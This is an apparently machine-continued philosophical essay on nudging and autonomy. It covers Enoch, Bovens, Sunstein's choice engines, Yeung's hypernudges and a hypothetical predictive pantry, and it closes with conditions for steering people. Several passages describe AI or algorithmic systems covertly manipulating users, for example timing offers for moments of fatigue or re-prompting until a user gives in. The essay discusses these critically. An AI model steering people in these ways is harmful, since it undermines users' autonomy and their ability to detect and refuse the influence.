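Choice architecture is unavoidable in the sense that a cafeteria must put its food somewhere, but nobody has to place the food with the aim of changing what people take. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, accepts that bacon has no natural place on a cafeteria counter. He still sees a difference between an owner who puts it out of sight to influence a customer and one who puts it there for no particular reason, even though the customer is equally likely to miss it either way.

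### Bypassing the chooser's reasons

One objection, which the philosophers Luc Bovens, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch have all pressed in some form, is that nudges bypass people's reasoning:

1. People act with full autonomy only when they act on considerations they would accept as reasons.
2. Many nudges work through something people would not accept as a reason, such as an item's position on a shelf.
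3. People who follow these nudges therefore act with less than full autonomy.

Bovens (2008) illustrates this with car radios in *The Ethics of Nudge*. People readily add an expensive radio when they buy a car, but would never spend that much on the same radio the next day. When someone points this out, they usually try to make their choices consistent. Bovens concludes that they had been acting on a rule they could not identify with.

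The objection does not apply to everything called nudging. A text message reminding a patient to take a pill, for example, works through a reason the patient already accepts. Bovens makes a similar exception for public advertising that informs people or draws their attention to good reasons.

The best reply is that people rarely start reasoning about a choice just because a nudge is removed. If the cafeteria moves the fruit to the back, position still influences the customers, but now it favours cake. The trials of disclosed nudges also count against the idea that people generally correct for a nudge once they know about it. But people may follow a disclosed default because they take it as sensible advice or because they can't be bothered to change it, and only the first involves much reasoning.

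Enoch offers a version of the objection that this reply doesn't answer. He imagines a customer who keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist, and a cafeteria owner who therefore keeps it away from eye level. The customer has sovereignty, since they can still take the bacon, and nonalienation, since leaving it fits their deepest commitments. Enoch thinks something is still missing, because a good explanation of why they left without bacon has to mention where the owner put it. If they had resisted unaided, they would have kept to their commitments because they exercised control. Enoch compares the nudged customer to a skilled archer whose arrow hits the bullseye by luck.

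This version does not depend on people being irrational. Enoch describes someone who brings up holidays only after a good dinner, when their partner is more likely to agree. The partner may even reason better after a meal, but their answer still depends partly on the timing when it should have depended on their own judgement. So an AI system could reduce a person's autonomy without exploiting any bias.

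The loss of autonomy is greater the more the nudge explains the person's choice. Enoch finds a small loss even when a cafeteria announces its nudges at the door, or when someone leaves their own chocolate in another office to avoid eating it. He does not conclude that all such nudges are wrong. If the kosher customer would otherwise give in and eat bacon most days, and bitterly regret it, hiding the bacon may be well worth the loss.

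### The inner rational agent

A different objection concerns the standard that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Nudges work only where people's choices depend on how someone presents the options.
2. In those cases, the choices themselves cannot show what people judge to be best.
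3. The planner must therefore work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.
4. This gives a usable answer only if choices made under those conditions would no longer depend on the presentation.
5. Nobody has given a good reason to think so.
6. The planner therefore has no good grounds for claiming to follow people's own judgement.

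Infante and colleagues say that behavioural economists implicitly picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test this picture, they imagine SuperReasoner, who resembles an ordinary man called Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to all published information. Joe is more likely to take cream cake when it is prominently displayed. The display might tempt SuperReasoner too, because intelligence and self-control don't determine how much a person should want cake.

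Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who had been given the mug and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but better reasoning would not show which figure is the mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when people pay more than they need to for identical electricity.

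Some defenders accept the criticism and make a weaker claim. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who would first discard choices people made when something impaired their attention or understanding. The planner would then rank two options only if people chose consistently between them however they were presented. The planner can say that fruit is better for Joe if he always takes it over cake, but can't say which is better if his choice still changes with the display. The proposal doesn't assume an inner agent, but it may give no guidance in many of the cases where nudges have the most effect.

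*The Econ within or the Econ above* keeps the more ambitious aim of correcting preferences. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Correcting a preference could then mean making a person's attitudes consistent, without supposing that the person has a perfect reasoner hidden inside. But there may be several ways to do this. Someone who wants both to eat Doritos every night and to lose weight could become consistent by giving up either wish.

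The same difficulty applies to the considered choice D∗. If the test that Ludwig and colleagues propose shows that a person's choice keeps changing with the framing, there may be no single considered choice for a system to follow. In that case, the system should ask the person or leave them alone.

Unstable preferences are also a problem for critics of nudging. Schubert (2015) argues that most people on both sides use ideas of autonomy that do not suit agents with limited attention and inconsistent preferences. The bypassing objection, for example, depends on whether someone acted on reasons they accept, but the reasons they accept may change within hours.

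### Personalising the goal and personalising the means

Even people with stable preferences want different things, so a single nudge can help some and harm others. Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* describes research by Linda Thunström and colleagues in which a nudge made both spendthrifts and tightwads spend less. This moved the spendthrifts closer to their best level of spending and the tightwads further from theirs. Similarly, Sunstein (2024) notes that some people would pay not to receive the reports that energy companies send to encourage households to save electricity.

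Mills (2020), in *Personalized nudging*, distinguishes two ways to fit a nudge to a person. "Choice personalisation" changes what the nudge steers them towards. If a pension contribution of 6 percent is too much for John and too little for Susan, a planner could set his default at 4 percent and hers at 8. "Delivery personalisation" changes the type of nudge used. Sasha, who puts things off, gets a default, while Rory, who cares what others think, is told what most people do. The two can be combined.

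| | Same means for everyone | Means fitted to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal for everyone | Every pantry puts the Doritos on the top shelf | Every pantry cuts down on Doritos by whatever method works best on its owner |
| Goal fitted to the person | Every pantry shows a weekly suggestion: one bag for the office worker, five for the athlete | Every pantry pursues its owner's own number by whatever method works best on them |

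Fitting a nudge's goal to each person answers the complaint that one nudge cannot suit everybody, but only if the goal is right, and data about similar people may not be enough to find it. Bovens considers a member of a group that usually regrets a certain choice, who is confident of being an exception. This person may be right, and a system that set their goal from the group's record would then push them the wrong way unless they could correct it.

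Tailoring the method of nudging to each person makes the complaint about control more serious. Suppose 40 people in 100 would choose the healthy option anyway. A standard nudge raises this to 50, so one in five of those who choose it do so because of the nudge. If using the best method for each person raises it to 80, half of them do so because of the nudge. On Enoch's view, the more the nudge explains a person's choice, the more autonomy they lose, so the most effective method for each person is also the one that most reduces their control.

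### Hidden power

*‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016), the essay that introduced the term, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump affects every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps gives each driver different directions and recalculates them when the driver takes another turning. Systems like Google Maps adjust to what the person does and to trends in the whole population, and they send data back to the designer, who may use it for something else. A single change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

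Together with Pettit's view that people are unfree when others can interfere in their choices at will, Yeung's criticisms support this argument:

1. A company that continually adjusts what each person sees can steer people in ways they cannot detect or check.
2. People are less autonomous when someone has this power over them, even if they use it kindly.
3. Accepting a company's terms of service does not make the power legitimate, because people cannot know what they are agreeing to.
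4. Hypernudging therefore reduces autonomy, and ordinary consent does not solve the problem.

Yeung supports the claim about consent with an estimate that reading every privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether emotions spread between users, and claimed they had consented by accepting its terms. Yeung replies that users could not have expected such an experiment when they signed up, and that Facebook probably had not thought of it then either. She also argues that agreeing to share data does not waive a person's separate right not to be deceived.

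The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. By this definition, timing offers for the hour when the pantry's owner is most tired would be manipulation if the owner had no idea this was happening, but openly trying to persuade them would not.

Predictive nudging can also threaten both informational privacy, which is control over who knows things about you, and decisional privacy, which is protection from unwanted interference in your choices. Someone might let a watch count their steps but object if it uses the count to predict when they are least able to resist a suggestion. Deleting the data would protect both kinds of privacy, but a promise not to sell it would not stop the interference.

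Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, replies that critics have not defined hypernudges well enough. Personalisation does not distinguish them from ordinary nudges, since a simple script can send different reminders to students who have and haven't started a financial aid application. Ordinary nudges can also be hidden, and many still work when they are not hidden. Mills therefore defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", rather than as single, unusually powerful nudges.

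This definition answers some of the criticism but reveals a more specific problem. A driver who ignores a speed hump faces no further prompt from it, since the hump "does not chase the driver down the road". But when someone refuses a suggestion from a hypernudging system, the system makes another. Suppose a person refuses any single prompt 90 percent of the time. If the refusals are independent, they will refuse all ten of ten prompts only about 35 percent of the time, and less often if the system learns from each refusal. Each prompt may therefore meet Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid, even though the series as a whole does not. Mills cites Lanzing's observation that people can escape the prompts completely only by giving up the service.

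He also doubts that giving users a few controls would be enough. A feed might let people choose how much weight to give a post's recency, popularity and similarity to what they have read before, but they would still not know how the company measures similarity. If the feed used 100 variables and let people adjust five, the company would have chosen which five.

Who sets a system's goal matters more for autonomy than how often the system adjusts. Google Maps is an odd example for critics to use, because Sunstein compares helpful nudges to a GPS device, though both comparisons make sense. A navigation system keeps correcting the driver, but towards a destination the driver entered. A feed may correct its user just as persistently towards more time on the platform, which the user never asked for.

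### Choice engines

Sunstein thinks AI could make nudging more respectful. In *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) and related papers, he proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose and that the law might authorise or require. One might, for example, show a family which refrigerator would cost least to buy and run, given how they live. Such systems could correct for missing information and for biases that lead people to make choices that leave them worse off later. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants choice engines to be highly personalised and to leave people largely free to choose otherwise. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024), he warns that self-interested companies might use the same tools to exploit people's biases.

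A choice engine can fit both the goal and the means to the person, so the objection that nudges are uniform does not apply to it, but the objection about control does. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Rules against exploitation would help with dishonest companies but would not address this concern.

Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek in its case for free choice, since both stressed how much individuals know about their own situation. The Cosmos Institute essay points out that this reason weakens if an AI system knows a person's situation better than they do, including what they will want next year. Sunstein would still let people refuse the system's advice. But if people's knowledge of their own situation were the only reason to let them choose, there would be no reason to let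 them refuse the advice of a system that never made mistakes.

### A pantry that is never wrong

Suppose the pantry always stocks exactly what its owner would have chosen after careful thought, so the error ε is zero, and the owner never orders anything. What the owner loses depends on what autonomy is.

| Account of autonomy | What the owner loses |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Dworkin: acting on desires one endorses | Little, since they eat what they endorse eating, though they have less occasion to ask whether they endorse it |
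| Raz: mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence | Nothing at first, but perhaps a good deal if they forget how to choose or can no longer easily get other food |
| Pettit: nobody can interfere at will | Security, if the manufacturer could change the orders without answering to them, however good its record |
| Enoch: sovereignty, nonalienation, and the right link between them | Their say in the matter, and the achievement of keeping to their commitments by their own choice |

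Letting the owner reject any delivery would restore their sovereignty but not fully restore the link, because the prediction would still be the main reason the pantry's contents fit their commitments. The owner's values do explain the prediction, and one could argue that this keeps the link intact, but the owner hasn't exercised any control. Similarly, a friend who always orders correctly for you in restaurants acts on your tastes, but you might still want to choose for yourself.

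Over time, it also becomes unclear what the owner "would have chosen". After five years, this could mean what the present owner would pick if they went to a shop, or what they would be picking if they had kept shopping all along. Had they kept shopping, they might have bought fennel by mistake and loved it, or learned to cook for a new partner. A pantry could predict the present owner's choices perfectly and still have no way to predict the choices they would be making after those experiences. People form some of their preferences by choosing, so a system that does all the choosing influences preferences even when it isn't designed to.

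Bovens worries that repeated nudging could make people less able to take responsibility for their own lives. He calls this an empirical question that is hard to test. If people took less responsibility in countries with more paternalistic policies, the policies might be the cause or the result.

Much of this hardly matters when the pantry is ordering tinned tomatoes. Raz is concerned with the course of a whole life, and someone who delegates their grocery shopping may have more time for decisions they care about. But if the owner forgot their mother's birthday and the pantry sent her the cake they would have picked, something would be missing even though the cake was right. In cases like this, part of the value lies in the person having made the choice.

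### Autonomy as one more preference

Perhaps a good enough predictor could take all this into account by treating autonomy as another preference to satisfy. If the owner likes choosing cheese but not washing-up liquid, the pantry could ask about the cheese and order the washing-up liquid.

*Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* defends the view that valuing autonomy means giving priority to what people want for their own lives, and that it makes sense to bring about as much of what they want as possible. Other people's wishes about how someone should live do not count. If a young man wants to leave a strict religious community, it does not matter how many of its members want him to stay. The view also allows deferring to imprudent choices, such as putting a weak present preference ahead of a strong future one. A pantry designed on this basis might send the Doritos its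 owner asks for tonight, while one that followed the owner's considered preferences would not.

The approach is right to allow for people who do not want to make every decision. But a system could satisfy a person's wish to choose by weakening that wish. An owner who found the pantry convenient might gradually stop wanting to be asked, and the pantry would then get a perfect score even if it never asked.

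Weighing autonomy against other preferences also puts it at risk. Mitelut and colleagues warned that a system may sacrifice agency if it treats agency as one objective among many. If autonomy were sacrificed in this way, the owner would lose the right to refuse whenever the system predicted they would use it badly enough.

Adding up autonomy across people is even harder to accept. The essay considers the philosophers' case of pushing one man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. It concludes that pushing him maximises autonomy, because five people get the future they want instead of one. It adds that, in practice, there are good reasons to give people rights against such treatment. Many people, however, see autonomy as a limit on what others may do to a person, even for the sake of other people's autonomy. They would not let a manufacturer read one family's messages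 against its will to serve five other families better.

How much a person wants to choose is therefore a good guide to how often a system should ask them, but not to who should have the final say, because the person needs that authority most when the system has misjudged or changed what they want.

### Thought partners

Ludwig and colleagues propose that algorithms should help people work out which choice is right for them instead of pushing them towards one. They call such an algorithm a thought partner and describe it as a tool people use, unlike a nudge, which is done to them.

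One of their examples is the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already spent. In a classic study, students imagined that an airline had nearly finished developing a plane when a rival produced a better and cheaper one. 85 percent said they would spend the last 10 percent of the budget to finish the plane, but most said no when the question left out the money already spent. Ludwig and colleagues put the problem to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which advised ignoring past spending and asking what the remaining money would buy. They did not test whether this advice would have changed the students' minds.

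A thought partner of this kind largely avoids the bypassing objection because it offers reasons that the person can accept or reject. But a chatbot has to use some tone and mention some considerations first, and these choices can still nudge. Enoch imagines an employer who gives workers good arguments for saving, but in a deep voice because people trust deep voices. The employer is partly persuading the workers and partly nudging them.

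The proposal is less clear about how much thinking the person should do. Ludwig and colleagues define their goal by the outcome, regardless of who or what does the thinking. They say that algorithms could do much of the reflection, and that designers will have to weigh the mental effort of reflecting against the benefits of agency. An algorithm that did all of the reflection would be equivalent to the pantry that is never wrong.

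Ludwig and colleagues also propose using algorithms to train people to decide better. They model this on Becoming a Man, a programme in which young men in Chicago met weekly to discuss and practise noticing their own biases. In two randomised trials, it reduced arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 percent. The programme used no algorithm, but Ludwig and colleagues think software could provide similar practice at much lower cost. Training would also address Bovens's worry, since people could still use what they had learned after they stopped using the software.

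### Conditions for steering people

These arguments suggest four conditions under which a system can steer people and leave most of their autonomy intact.

The first is disclosure. Bovens distinguishes announcing a type of influence from making each instance of it detectable. A government could announce that it uses subliminal images, but viewers still couldn't spot one. In a cafeteria, a watchful customer can see that the salad comes first and complain if they suspect a bad motive. Bovens thinks it is enough that people could detect each nudge if they paid attention. Personalised systems make this much harder, because each user sees a different arrangement and has nothing to compare it with. The pantry should therefore be able to show its owner what it did to influence them, why, and what it would have ordered otherwise.

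Suggestions also have to be easy to refuse, and designers should judge this over the whole series of prompts. If the owner turns down a suggestion to buy less cheese, the pantry should make no more suggestions about it until the owner brings it up. The owner should also be able to switch off the suggestions and keep the deliveries.

The person should set the goal, as a driver enters a destination. If an owner asks the pantry to keep them to one small bag of Doritos a week, a designer could reasonably look for ways to help. That goal does not justify every method that works. Falsely telling the owner that the shop has run out would keep them to one bag, but it would fail the condition of disclosure.

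Finally, people need room to change their minds, which is hard to combine with holding them to a goal. One compromise is to let the owner raise the limit at any time but delay the change until the next morning, without allowing the pantry to encourage it. By then, a late-evening craving would usually have passed, but an owner who had really changed their mind would still want the higher limit. To guard against slower influence, the owner could occasionally do their own shopping for a week and see whether they still wanted what the pantry had been sending.

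Some critics would still object if these conditions were met. On Pettit's view, the owner remains in the manufacturer's power if the company can withdraw the settings at will, so someone outside the company has to be able to enforce them. Enoch would still find some loss of autonomy in a nudge the owner had asked for.

A nudge that fails one of these tests is not always wrong. An employer who enrols workers in a pension at 6 percent has set the goal for them. That may be justified for workers who would otherwise never get round to saving, particularly if the first payslip clearly shows the deduction and how to stop it. Setting the goal is harder to justify when a company knows enough about each worker to ask what they want, but instead uses that knowledge to find the message they are least likely to refuse.
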